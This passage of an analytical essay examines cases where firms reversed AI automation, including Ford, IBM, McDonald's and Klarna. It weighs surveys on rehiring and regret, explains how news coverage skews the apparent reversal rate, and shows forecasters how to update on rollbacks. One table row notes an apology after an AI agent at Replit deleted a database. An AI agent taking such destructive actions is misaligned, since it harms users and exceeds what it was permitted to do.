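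Press accounts disagree about how much harm Ford's AI tools did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label news reports about AI incidents. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) lists 11 articles, of which the monitor labelled seven as reports of harm caused by AI and four as reports of a company adjusting its methods. It gave two Bloomberg articles different labels. The labels are not evidence about Ford's cars, but the split reflects how little Ford disclosed about which defects its AI had caused or missed.

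Losing experienced staff contributed to Ford's reversal at least as much as the software did. Poon said many of Ford's best engineers had retired or left before the company put their knowledge into its AI systems (Moore, 2026, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*). The rehired veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews, train junior engineers and improve the data behind the AI tools. Ford would probably not have needed 350 of them if its AI had matched the engineers who left, so the AI's lack of ability was part of the cause. But the junior engineers lacked the same knowledge, and a carmaker that had lost its experts without adopting any AI might have had to hire replacements too.

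Ford also kept automating while it hired. Politis' *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Checks Fall Short* reports that in October 2025 the company told investors of 900 AI cameras in its plants. By June 2026 it had more than 1,000, across 33 plants. For the 2026 model of one large SUV, Ford's Kentucky truck plant added 203 human inspectors and used six times as many AI inspection tools as at the previous year's launch. Brogang reports that Ford now runs more than 100,000 AI-powered tests on its vehicle software.

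Ford's results have improved, but the cause is hard to isolate. The company rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power survey of new buyers, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. It had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams in 2023, replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and begun to work with suppliers earlier. The biggest improvement was in infotainment. Ford attributes it to better software, which engineers who review hardware designs are unlikely to have affected much. The ranking therefore can't show that people fixed problems caused by AI.

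### IBM's hiring plan

In *The Work AI Handed Back*, Illingworth (2026) discusses Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank as three reversals but argues that none of the firms found the technology incapable of the work. He thinks they counted what the automation produced and overlooked what people had been doing unnoticed. This explanation fits the bank fairly well, but it is too generous to Ford's tools, given what Poon said about them, and there was no reversal at IBM.

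In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States, and Quartz presents this as a response to the 6% of requests that IBM's HR assistant could not resolve.

IBM defines the 94% that the assistant handles as the "containment rate of common questions". In customer service, containment normally means that a contact ends without a person stepping in, so an employee who accepted a wrong answer would count as a success. The figure also leaves out uncommon questions. IBM designed the service for AI to take the routine questions and human advisers the complicated ones, and it still works that way. The remaining 6% is therefore part of the plan.

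The timing does not fit the story either, because Fortune (2024) reported the 94% figure in July 2024, 19 months before the hiring announcement. If the leftover requests had been the reason, IBM would have hired mainly in HR. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* says that the new jobs are in all its business units, including software, consulting, infrastructure and marketing. Nickle LaMoreaux, the head of HR, said that without junior staff now there would be nobody to promote in three to five years. *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026) says that junior HR staff will spend more of their time stepping in when chatbots need help, which implies that the chatbots will stay.

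An older error makes IBM's supposed reversal look larger. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs and that AI could replace about 7,800 of them in the coming years. *IBM to Stop Hiring for Jobs Replaceable by AI* (Maurer, 2023) reports this as a plan about future hiring. Within a week a widely viewed social media post claimed that IBM had fired 7,800 people because of AI. PressOne.PH's fact-checkers rated the claim false. Two years later The Week's *IBM's hiring reset* (2025) still reported that IBM had automated nearly 8,000 jobs and was quietly trying to hire the same number of people.

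Krishna's own figure was far smaller. He said in May 2025 that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees and that total employment had risen because IBM spent the savings on programmers and salespeople (Shibu, 2025, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). IBM announced thousands of job cuts that autumn, a week after Krishna promised to hire more graduates. A spokesperson told Fortune that the cuts and the new hiring together would leave IBM's US headcount roughly flat. So the 2026 plan may change the makeup of IBM's workforce more than its size.

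### Job cuts credited to AI

In IBM's case, outsiders credited AI with job cuts that had not happened. Firms can also credit AI with cuts they made for other reasons, which some management experts call "AI-washing". The Finance Sector Union accused Commonwealth Bank of this, saying the bank had tried to "dress up job cuts as innovation", according to Information Age.

The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts US job cuts by the reason employers give. In 2025 employers attributed nearly 55,000 cuts to AI, or 4.5% of about 1.2 million. In May 2026 alone they attributed 38,579 to AI, about 40% of that month's total and more than eight times the 2025 monthly average for cuts attributed to AI. But total cuts did not rise, since the May total works out to about 96,000, slightly below the 2025 average of 100,000 a month.

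One month is a small sample, and AI may have replaced more people while other causes of job cuts eased. Still, a large new source of job losses would normally raise the total, so the figures are at least as consistent with firms attributing to AI cuts that they would have made anyway. Firms have a motive to do this, because crediting AI rather than weak sales makes them appear to investors to be modernising.

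Cuts that firms honestly describe as AI-related can still have different causes. Bussewitz notes that cuts described this way include jobs that firms consider redundant and jobs they eliminate to free up money for AI. In the second case, no AI system has taken over the work. If the firm later refills those jobs, it has changed its budget, and the rehiring is not evidence about the AI.

Suppose a retailer cuts 200 office staff because sales have fallen, tells investors that AI made the cuts possible, and hires 100 people when sales recover. A reporter would reasonably describe this as an AI reversal, because the firm itself credited AI for the cuts. The case would fail the test for cause, because no AI system had replaced anyone and there are no errors to compare.

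Mislabelling can also hide a real failure. The Washington Times reports that IBM, Salesforce, Google and Meta have added undisclosed numbers of workers in redefined roles to help steer their AI services. A firm that hires people because its AI needs constant correction can truthfully describe their roles as new.

### McDonald's tries again

In June 2026, nearly two years after it gave up on IBM's drive-through ordering system, McDonald's presented a new one, ArchIQ, built with Google Cloud. Techlicious (2026) reports that ArchIQ was taking orders at five Chicago-area restaurants. PYMNTS reports that every McDonald's in the United States is receiving the Google hardware needed for a wider launch, though the company has not given a date.

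Errors were probably not the only reason McDonald's ended its test with IBM. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* reports that the company had launched a partnership with Google Cloud in December 2023, six months before ending the test, that included plans for generative AI. McDonald's also told Fortune (2024) that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants' future". A company that had found a better supplier might have said the same, and might have switched even if the IBM system had been as accurate as its staff.

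McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told the Los Angeles Times that ArchIQ was about 90% accurate, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). The IBM system got about 85% of orders right in 2021. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of wrong orders fell by about a third in five years, which is modest compared with the progress on most benchmarks. ArchIQ may be attempting more orders without help, which would make the same accuracy harder to reach, but McDonald's has not published how often staff take over.

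A small gain in accuracy can still determine whether automation saves money. In the earlier invented example, the system was 85% accurate and staff were 95% accurate, and the extra errors cancelled the saving of 30 cents per order. At 90% accuracy, the extra errors would cost only 15 cents per order, leaving half the saving. On those assumptions, the firm could have been right to withdraw the 85% system and to install a 90% one.

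### How strong the evidence of failure is in each case

The table sorts the main cases by the evidence that the AI did the work badly. *Measured* means somebody published a count of errors. *Admitted* means the people responsible accept that the system fell short but have given no error rate. *Alleged* means others blame errors for the change, and the firm disputes this or has not confirmed it. *Absent* means the public record gives a different reason and no sign that errors mattered. The last column answers the question about cause, mostly with judgements from incomplete information.

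Only the McDonald's and CNET cases include a figure for how often the AI made mistakes. The McDonald's figure is from 2021 and CNET's is from early 2023, and neither comes with an error rate for people doing the same work. For the later reversals in the table, the only evidence is an admission or an accusation, and some have no evidence at all, so none of them shows how often a recent model fails in a job.

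| Case | Evidence of an ability failure | What it rests on | Same reversal with no more errors than staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | Measured | About 85% of orders right in 2021 | Possibly, because it had a new supplier |
| CNET | Measured | Corrections to 41 of 77 articles | Probably not |
| Ford | Admitted | Poon's account of the design tools | Partly, because it had lost its experts |
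| Klarna | Admitted | Chief executive said quality had fallen | Possibly, because some customers want a person |
| Taco Bell | Admitted | Technology chief said people might do better when lines are long | Probably not |
| Apple's news summaries | Admitted | Later warning that summaries may change a headline's meaning | Probably not |
| Replit | Admitted | Chief executive's apology for the deleted database | Probably not |
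| Judge Wingate's chambers | Admitted | Letter to the Senate about the faulty order | Probably not |
| Starbucks | Alleged | Employees' reports of miscounts | Unclear, because the firm says it wanted uniform counting |
| Amazon | Alleged | Anonymous staff, though Amazon concedes one case of wrong advice | Unclear |
| Air Canada | Alleged | One wrong answer, with no confirmed link to the chatbot's disappearance | Unclear |
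| Commonwealth Bank | Absent | Bank's admission that it had misjudged its need for staff | Probably |
| Hill Dickinson | Absent | Heavy use of AI outside the firm's policy | Probably |
| IBM | Absent | A hiring plan across all business units | No reversal took place |

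## How often automation is reversed, and which reversals become public

Fourteen cases cannot show how often firms reverse automation, because nobody has counted the firms that automated similar work and kept it that way. News stories usually cite a figure between 30% and 55%. Most of these figures come from companies that sell staffing, HR software or advice. Some are percentages of managers, some of firms that cut jobs, and others of the jobs or the workers.

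### How many firms cut staff at all

A firm can only rehire for jobs it has cut, so a rehiring rate depends on how many firms cut jobs because of AI. The best figures are for customer service. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025. Only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the share was 21% in a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders. Organisations that reduced staff had cut an average of 16.7% of their agents over 18 months. If all 275 organisations were the same size, these cuts would equal 3.5% of their combined agents.

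The share of organisations that had cut staff barely changed between the surveys, although the models improved a great deal. Leaders had expected more cuts. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027. Most staff reductions happen without layoffs; in the later survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and only 20% reported forced reductions.

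Of the 275 leaders, 7% (about 19) said their organisations had rehired people after earlier cuts, and another 11% said they planned to within 18 months. About 58 organisations had cut staff because of AI, so at most a third of those had rehired. The true share is probably lower, because the rehiring question seems to have covered cuts made for any reason. If it covered only AI cuts, and no organisation gave both answers, 86% of the organisations that cut staff because of AI would have rehired or be planning to, which is hard to believe.

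### Three in ten of which employers?

The most repeated rehiring figure comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm that surveyed more than 2,000 US hiring managers. TechSpot gives it as 29%, with the highest rates in finance (44%) and human resources (35%). Robert Half describes the result in two incompatible ways. *Navigating the AI era* reports that three in ten *of those who eliminated positions* after adopting AI have added them back, while *The AI hiring paradox* reports that three in ten *employers* eliminated positions and later added them back.

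If 39% of employers cut jobs because of AI, the highest estimate from any of these surveys, then on the narrower reading 11% of all employers cut jobs and later restored them. On the wider reading 29% did, which would be about three quarters of those who made cuts.

The same confusion surrounds a later figure. Thubron's *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* reports that 32% of US hiring managers had cut a role primarily because of AI and then rehired for it or a similar one. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) gives almost the same figure for the United States and Canada, but as a share of the managers who had cut a role. The second reading is much more plausible. If the figure covered all hiring managers, the share who had cut roles and rehired for them would exceed the share of customer service organisations that had cut any, even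 though customer service is among the functions most exposed to AI.

Some of the rehiring had little to do with AI's abilities. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* covers a Robert Half survey of 1,365 Canadian hiring managers, in which 34% of those who had cut roles restored them. These managers could give more than one reason. 38% said AI needed more human oversight than expected, 38% said business had grown, and 37% said their teams had not fully adopted the tools.

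The least believable figure comes from a mid-2026 online survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, which the employment-test company SHL paid for. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that 19% of the Americans said they had lost a job to AI and that the same employer had then asked them back. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be some 30 million people. HRD's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* reports that by September Challenger had counted 116,175 US job cuts in 2026 that employers attributed to AI, or about 171,000 including 2025. Challenger counts only announced cuts, but it would have had to miss more than 99% of job losses to AI for SHL's figure to be right. More likely, many respondents used "replaced by AI" loosely.

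The headline of *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026), a Fortune article, then changed the denominator, making the 19% the share of *workers replaced by AI* whose employers are asking them back. SHL did not find this, although it sounds more reasonable. Some people who are invited back decline and others cannot agree terms, so an invitation to return does not always restore a job.

### Regret about job cuts

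The claim that 55% of businesses regret replacing people with AI comes from Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software. It hired the research firm Vitreous World to survey 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations in eight countries in February and March 2025. Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2025) reports that 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and that 55% of that group said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. That is about 250 leaders, or 21% of the sample. Orgvue's press release, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), gives the 55% as a share of that 39% in its text but not in its headline.

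A wrong decision about redundancies does not necessarily mean that the AI failed. A manager may have cut too many people, cut the wrong ones or handled the process badly, and Orgvue's results do not distinguish between these cases.

The country figures are less reliable. Four of the eight countries had only 40 respondents each, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. The report's text and chart also differ on the share of leaders who had made redundancies. The text gives 48% for the US and 34% for Britain, while the chart gives 46% and 32%. The chart is probably right, because its country figures, weighted by sample size, average to the overall 39%.

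Leaders also regret cuts that have nothing to do with AI. Fortune (2023) reports an earlier Orgvue survey of more than 500 leaders, in which 93% admitted making snap decisions to cut costs, and 38% of those leaders already regretted them. The two surveys' questions differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not be exact, but much of the 55% probably reflects the regret that follows any hasty cost-cutting.

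Orgvue has since asked about rehiring directly, and HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that 32% of organisations that cut jobs in expectation of AI savings later rehired staff. In the same research, 43% of organisations gave the economy as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring. Gartner (2026) similarly estimated that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 happened because AI had made employees more productive. A firm that cut jobs in the hope of AI savings may never have had a working AI system to roll back.

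### Forecasts quoted as findings

*Predictions 2026*, from the research firm Forrester, says "We expect half of AI-attributed layoffs to be quietly reversed", with the jobs returning offshore or at lower pay. This prediction is widely cited as a claim that firms are already reversing half of AI layoffs. A later Forrester press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, says the firm's predictions "reveal" that over half will be reversed, but it gives no new data to support the larger number or the firmer verb.

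Forrester is also cited for the 55% regret figure, for example by ITPro. The hiring-software company Harver bases its article *Why 55% of Employers Now Regret AI-Driven Layoffs* on the figure, and credits Computerworld's account of a Forrester report without naming the survey behind it. Orgvue had published the same percentage months earlier. If Forrester was quoting Orgvue, both figures come from the same survey.

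Gartner has published at least three forecasts that are easy to confuse because they count different things.

- In December 2025 it predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations *expecting* major AI-driven cuts in customer service would drop those plans.
- In February 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the *companies* that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles.
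- In September 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the *employees* they had laid off because AI replaced them.

All three forecasts could come true, or only one. A company that lays off 100 people and rehires one of them for similar work counts fully towards the February forecast and hardly at all towards the September one. Gartner did not explain in its announcements how it arrived at the numbers.

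Gartner's analyst Kathy Ross told Gibson that the 7% of leaders who had rehired are early signs supporting the February forecast. They are, but by an upper estimate they make up a third of the leaders who cut staff, and half would have to rehire for the forecast to come true. The forecast shows what experienced analysts expect, but it isn't evidence of how often firms have already reversed automation.

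### What employment records show

Employment records don't depend on managers' memories or motives. Visier, which makes HR analytics software, examined records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). The rate has been fairly stable since 2018, though it has risen recently. It covers layoffs for every reason, and Visier could not tell which involved AI.

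Careerminds, which helps laid-off people find new work, surveyed 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year and got a very different result. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had already refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles and 35.6% had refilled more than half. Even if every organisation had refilled only the minimum in its range, the average would be 26% of roles, about five times Visier's rate.

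Some of that gap is real. Visier counts people who come back, whereas a firm can refill a role with somebody else, perhaps more cheaply. But a much lower rate of rehiring people can also produce the surveys' "three in ten" figures, because those figures count employers. If each laid-off person has a 5.3% chance of returning, independently of the others, a firm that lays off n people will rehire at least one of them with probability

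1 − 0.947^n

If each person a firm lays off has a slightly better than one-in-20 chance of being rehired, independently of the others, the chance that the firm rehires at least one is 32% for seven layoffs and 66% for 20. Firms tend to rehire people in clusters, so the true probabilities would be lower. Still, a survey could find that a third of firms had rehired somebody even if firms had restored only one job in 20, the same rate as before generative AI.

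### Abandoned AI projects and ordinary IT failures

Many AI projects end before any worker has lost a job, and the percentages in surveys of these projects are even higher. In a survey of more than 1,000 companies published in 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42% had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, the small trials that firms run before committing to a system. The 42% figure doesn't account for how many projects each firm tried, so a firm that dropped both of its two projects counts the same as one that dropped 110 of 200.

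The most famous number is the 95% in *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). News stories reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and about 300 public AI projects, and its own figures for task-specific AI tools are less dramatic.

| | Organisations that investigated it | Ran a pilot | Put it to use | Pilots that led to use |
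|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The last column is calculated by division. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never piloted a task-specific tool, so it is not a failure rate for pilots. About a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. Critics also objected to the small sample and to a definition of success that required a marked effect on productivity or profit within months. The group develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it has some interest in finding that existing tools disappoint.

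Many ordinary software projects also fail, so these percentages need a comparison. El Emam and Koru (2008) surveyed IT managers and found that organisations cancelled about 16% of projects in 2005 and 12% in 2007 before delivering anything. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported a cancellation rate of 31% in 1994, but other researchers could not check its data.

S&P's 46% is higher than any of these. However, a proof of concept is a cheap test that a firm may reasonably expect to drop, whereas the older surveys counted projects that already had a budget and a team. Nobody recorded how many software ideas firms tried and discarded before that stage. The comparison is a reason to expect a sizeable share of AI projects to fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor planning or lost funding, but it can't show that they fail more often than other software projects.

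### Who hears about a reversal

Even with an accurate survey, news stories would still shape people's impressions, and they cover some outcomes far more than others. A large job cut credited to AI makes headlines, so its reversal does too. A system that works as expected is not news after the launch. Firms and vendors publicise their successes, but a vendor has no reason to publish a case study about a customer who cancelled.

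Suppose firms make 1,000 deployments and reverse 50 of them, and the press reports 20 of those reversals. The press also covers 5% of the 950 systems that firms keep, or about 48. A reader who counts the reported cases finds 20 reversals among 68 and concludes that firms reverse about 30% of deployments, when the true rate is 5%.

The opposite can happen when firms keep reversals quiet. Suppose firms reverse 200 of the 1,000 deployments but only ten of those reversals become public, while firms and vendors advertise 160 of the remaining 800.

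| | Reversals make news | Reversals stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, of 1,000 deployments | 50 | 200 |
| Reversals that become public | 20 (40%) | 10 (5%) |
| Kept systems that become public | 48 (5%) | 160 (20%) |
| Reversal rate that readers see | 30% | 6% |
| True reversal rate | 5% | 20% |

Readers in the second world would think that firms reverse automation far less often than readers in the first, though they actually do so four times as often. The distortion depends only on how the two kinds of outcome compare in publicity. If f is the share of reversals that become public and g the share of kept systems that do, then

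odds that readers see = true odds × (f / g)

In the first case, f is eight times g, so readers see eight times the true odds of reversal. In the second, f is a quarter of g, so they see a quarter of the true odds. Covering more of both outcomes would not help unless the ratio of f to g changed.

Whether a reversal becomes public probably depends on the kind of automation. When a firm has announced layoffs and a union or customers are watching, as at Commonwealth Bank, it would struggle to restore the jobs in secret. But in Gartner's later survey, hiring freezes were more than twice as common as forced reductions, and a firm can lift a freeze by advertising jobs, which attracts little notice. Reversals are also hard to spot if the work returns under a new job title, as Gartner expects, or through an offshore contractor, as Forrester expects. Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that companies whose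 shareholders had welcomed the cuts may later have to reverse them "quietly, with their tail between their legs". Failed pilots are even less likely to become public.

It seems likely that firms reverse automation more often than the well-known cases suggest. Thubron's article, Bussewitz's article and Illingworth's essay together name only four firms as having gone back on automation (Ford, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and IBM), and IBM did not actually reverse anything. In a single Gartner survey, which covered only customer service, about 19 of 275 organisations said they had rehired after cuts, though some of those cuts had nothing to do with AI. Since the press also reports little about systems that work, this evidence does not establish whether readers overestimate or underestimate the proportion of deployments that are reversed.

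Repeated coverage of the same cases adds to the impression that reversals are common. Each new survey gives reporters a reason to retell them, and a reader who sees Klarna's reversal in ten articles may remember it as ten separate reversals.

Job cuts are an equally poor guide to whether automation succeeded. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those whose companies had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had also reduced their workforce. Companies with high returns had cut jobs about as often as those with low or negative returns. Counting every announced cut as a successful automation would therefore overestimate success, just as counting every rehire as a failure would overestimate failure.

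### Data that would give a real rate

Measuring the reversal rate properly would require listing deployments when they begin and checking all of them at fixed dates. Journalists start from reversals and vendors start from firms that still use the system, so both select cases by outcome, and their samples can't be used to estimate how often reversals happen.

The fixed dates matter because AI use is growing quickly and new systems have had little time to fail. Suppose firms reverse 10% of deployments, always after exactly a year, and the total number ever deployed doubles annually. At any moment half of all deployments are less than a year old, so a survey would find that firms had reversed only 5%. The measured rate would rise as growth slowed, even if the systems were no worse. Researchers can avoid this by comparing deployments of the same age.

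They would also need one definition of reversal and a measure of how much work people took back, so that a firm that restores one job in 50 would not count the same as a firm that withdraws its system.

Parts of such a data set already exist. Visier's payroll records show who left and who returned, and would be much more useful if employers marked which layoffs followed an AI deployment. Company filings are another source. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) drew on large American companies' annual reports and found that AI contributed to less than 10% of restructurings. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in their filings, but they need not report small rollbacks.

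AI vendors probably have the best records of reversals, because they can see which customers cancel, which use the system less, and which send more cases back to people. A vendor could publish the share of each year's customers who still use its system at the same scale 12 and 24 months later. That figure would miss firms that keep paying for a tool while staff quietly redo its work.

A sample of 1,000 randomly chosen deployments would be enough for a useful estimate of the overall reversal rate. If firms reversed 5% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.7% to 6.5%, which would rule out a rate of 30%. Estimating separate rates for each industry and model generation would require a sample several times larger. By the time researchers had two years of results, the models in the sample would be two years old.

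## How much a forecaster should move on a rollback

Nobody has collected the data needed to calculate a true reversal rate, so without knowing that rate, a forecaster has to judge the news that a firm has brought its staff back. How much the news matters depends mostly on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of use

Some forecasts are about what AI can do, such as the year in which a model will reliably fix software bugs that take a person two hours. Others are about how many firms use AI and how it affects jobs, revenue and productivity. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did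 when he spoke. The number of radiologists is good evidence for a forecast about jobs but almost no evidence about how well the models read scans.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) treats continued improvement in the best models as nearly certain but their economic impact as highly uncertain. It attributes much of that uncertainty to benchmarks that do not match economic tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, finds that technical forecasts are disconnected from economic ones. One attempt to connect them is GATE, a model from Epoch AI that combines a forecast of capabilities with estimates of how quickly firms deploy AI and how much productivity they gain.

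Rollbacks are mainly evidence about how much firms will use AI. A firm that reverses an automation has considered prices, staffing and customers as well as errors, and outsiders seldom learn which factor was decisive. A rollback is evidence about AI ability only when someone measured the errors of a known model.

Rollbacks are incomplete evidence even about AI use. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) compares several surveys and concludes that firms were rapidly taking up ready-made AI tools while the systems they built themselves struggled. Starbucks's counting app, the Australian bank's voice bot and the drive-through systems were each tailored to one firm's operations. A forecaster who watches only such projects will miss the many employees who use a general chatbot or coding assistant.

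### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of news should move a forecaster. It is the probability of the news if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the news if A is true / probability of the news if B is true)

Suppose a forecaster thinks the gap between benchmark scores and deployed performance is equally likely to last for years or to close within a year. During that year, at least one well-known firm publicly reverses an AI automation. The forecaster judges that at least one such reversal had a 90% chance of occurring if the gap lasts and a 70% chance if it closes. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3, which raises the probability that the gap lasts from 50% to about 56%.

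The 70% is high because most reversals in the news would happen even if the newest models were about to close the gap. Firms run older models, misjudge how many staff they need and cut jobs too quickly, and reporters like to write about the reversals that follow.

Suppose researchers test a current AI system and a firm's staff on the same real cases, and publish a clearly higher error rate for the AI. The forecaster judges this result 60% likely if the gap lasts and 15% likely if it closes. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the forecaster's probability that the gap lasts from 50% to 80%.

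| Starting belief that the gap will last for years | After a headline reversal | After a measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 50% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% |
| 80% | 84% | 94% |

All four probabilities are judgements, and a reader may prefer others. But moving from even odds to 80% on a headline alone requires a likelihood ratio of 4. If the headline is 90% likely when the gap lasts, it must be only 22.5% likely when the gap closes. That would leave a 77.5% chance, if the gap closes, that no well-known firm publicly backs out of an AI project all year, which is hard to believe when thousands of firms are trying the technology.

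Under the same assumptions, a year without a prominent reversal is more informative than a year with one. Such a year would have a 10% chance of occurring if the gap lasts and a 30% chance if it closes, so it would lower a forecaster's probability that the gap lasts from 50% to 25%. A forecaster who adjusts for every reversal but never for a quiet year will grow more pessimistic over time, whether or not the gap is closing.

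### Counting firms instead of articles

Ten articles about Klarna's rollback count as one piece of evidence. The later articles were almost certain to follow the first, however good current models are, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 90/70 for each article would wrongly move from 50% to 93%. Repeated coverage of a single survey, such as the one behind the claim that 55% of firms regret their AI job cuts, also counts only once.

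Reversals at separate firms can count as separate evidence if they are independent. Reversals at two firms that bought the same system from the same supplier are not. With a 90% chance of at least one prominent reversal in a year if the gap lasts and a 70% chance if it closes, independent reversals would average 2.3 a year in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Two or more in a year would then be 67% likely if the gap lasts and 34% likely if it closes, so a second reversal at an unrelated firm would bring a forecaster who started at 50% to 66%.

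This evidence weakens as more firms use AI. If twice as many firms automate, the average number of reversals doubles in either scenario, and the chance of at least one becomes 99% if the gap lasts and 91% if it closes. A forecaster who started at 50% that the gap lasts would then move only to 52% after seeing a headline about a reversal. Reversals can become more common in the news even as each deployment becomes more likely to succeed.

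### Dating the model

The forecaster also needs to know when the failed model was released, which can be years before the rollback makes the news. In METR's first experiment, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests newer models speed them up materially. A forecaster who cites the slowdown as a fact about current models is therefore about two years out of date.

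If the 50% time horizon doubles every 129 days, as METR's trend suggests, a model that was 18 months old when its rollback made the news had a horizon roughly one-nineteenth as long as that of the best model then available. That figure applies to software, and progress on handling telephone calls or reading photographs of shelves may have been much slower.

An old model's failure is almost equally likely whether or not today's gap is about to close, so its likelihood ratio for that question is close to 1. CNET's faulty finance articles from early 2023 should barely change anyone's forecast now. If a firm does not name its model, the model can be no newer than the system's launch, unless the firm upgraded it later.

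Old failures still matter for forecasts of how much AI is used. McDonald's took nearly two years to present a successor to the drive-through system it switched off in 2024, and its restaurants meanwhile gained nothing from better speech models.

### From a benchmark date to a deployment date

A forecaster can use such evidence to correct a benchmark trend instead of discarding it. The method starts from the date when models pass the benchmark and adds the delays that separate a pass from lasting deployment:

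deployment date = benchmark date + reliability lag + acceptance lag + adoption lag

The reliability lag is the time models need to get from a 50% success rate to the rate the job requires. The acceptance lag is the time until the people responsible for the work would accept as much of it as passes the tests. The adoption lag is the time firms need to put a good enough system into wide use.

For example, one job is fixing bugs that each take a programmer two hours in an established software project. GPT-5 passed the benchmark in August 2025, with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

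The success rate a job requires depends on whether anyone reviews the work. With review, an agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of one hour of writing per bug, so if instructing it and checking the result takes less than an hour, it is worth using and there is no reliability lag. Without review, a METR researcher's figure of 98% is a reasonable threshold for work that is hard to check. If the fitted curves from earlier extend to 98% and horizons keep doubling every 129 days, models would reach a two-hour horizon at that success rate between autumn 2027 (based on Claude Mythos Preview's curve) and mid-2028 (based on Claude Opus 4.6's).

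METR's maintainer study has enough data for a second estimate of the acceptance lag, besides the one from time horizons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, passed the tests on 30 of the study's 95 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, passed them on 63. A straight line through all five models' test scores rises by about 28 percentage points a year. Maintainers' merge rates averaged 24 points lower and rose by about 18 points a year, 9.6 points a year less than the test scores.

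The test score reached the merge rate's level about ten months before the merge rate did (24/28 of a year), and the merge rate would need about 16 months to reach the current test score (24/18 of a year). The estimate from time horizons, about a year, lies between them, but it uses the same patches and so isn't independent confirmation.

The adoption lag is the least certain. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 31% of respondents at large organisations said their employers had moved past pilots to scaling coding agents. The survey gives no earlier figure for coding agents, but the share of large organisations scaling AI agents of any kind rose by 13 points in a year. If coding agents spread at that pace, most large organisations would be scaling them by late 2027, 11 to 17 months after maintainers would have started to accept enough of the work. The last row of the table uses that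 delay for both versions of the job.

| | A programmer reviews every fix | Nobody reviews the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the job demands | 50% | 98% |
| Models pass the tests at that rate | August 2025 | Autumn 2027 to mid-2028 |
| Maintainers would accept the work at that rate | Mid- to late 2026 | Mid-2028 to late 2029 |
| Most large firms use it widely | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 to spring 2031 |

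For work without review, the corrected date is about four to six years after the benchmark date, compared with a little over two years for work with review. These dates are less precise than they look, because the acceptance lag comes from models released up to September 2025 and from tasks mostly shorter than two hours. Applying that lag at 98% is a guess, and the 98% horizons are far outside what METR can measure.

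Faster progress would shorten the technical delays. If horizons doubled twice as fast from December 2026 and the acceptance lag also halved, maintainers would accept unreviewed work at the required rate between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. The adoption lag might not change, in which case it would make up more of the wait.

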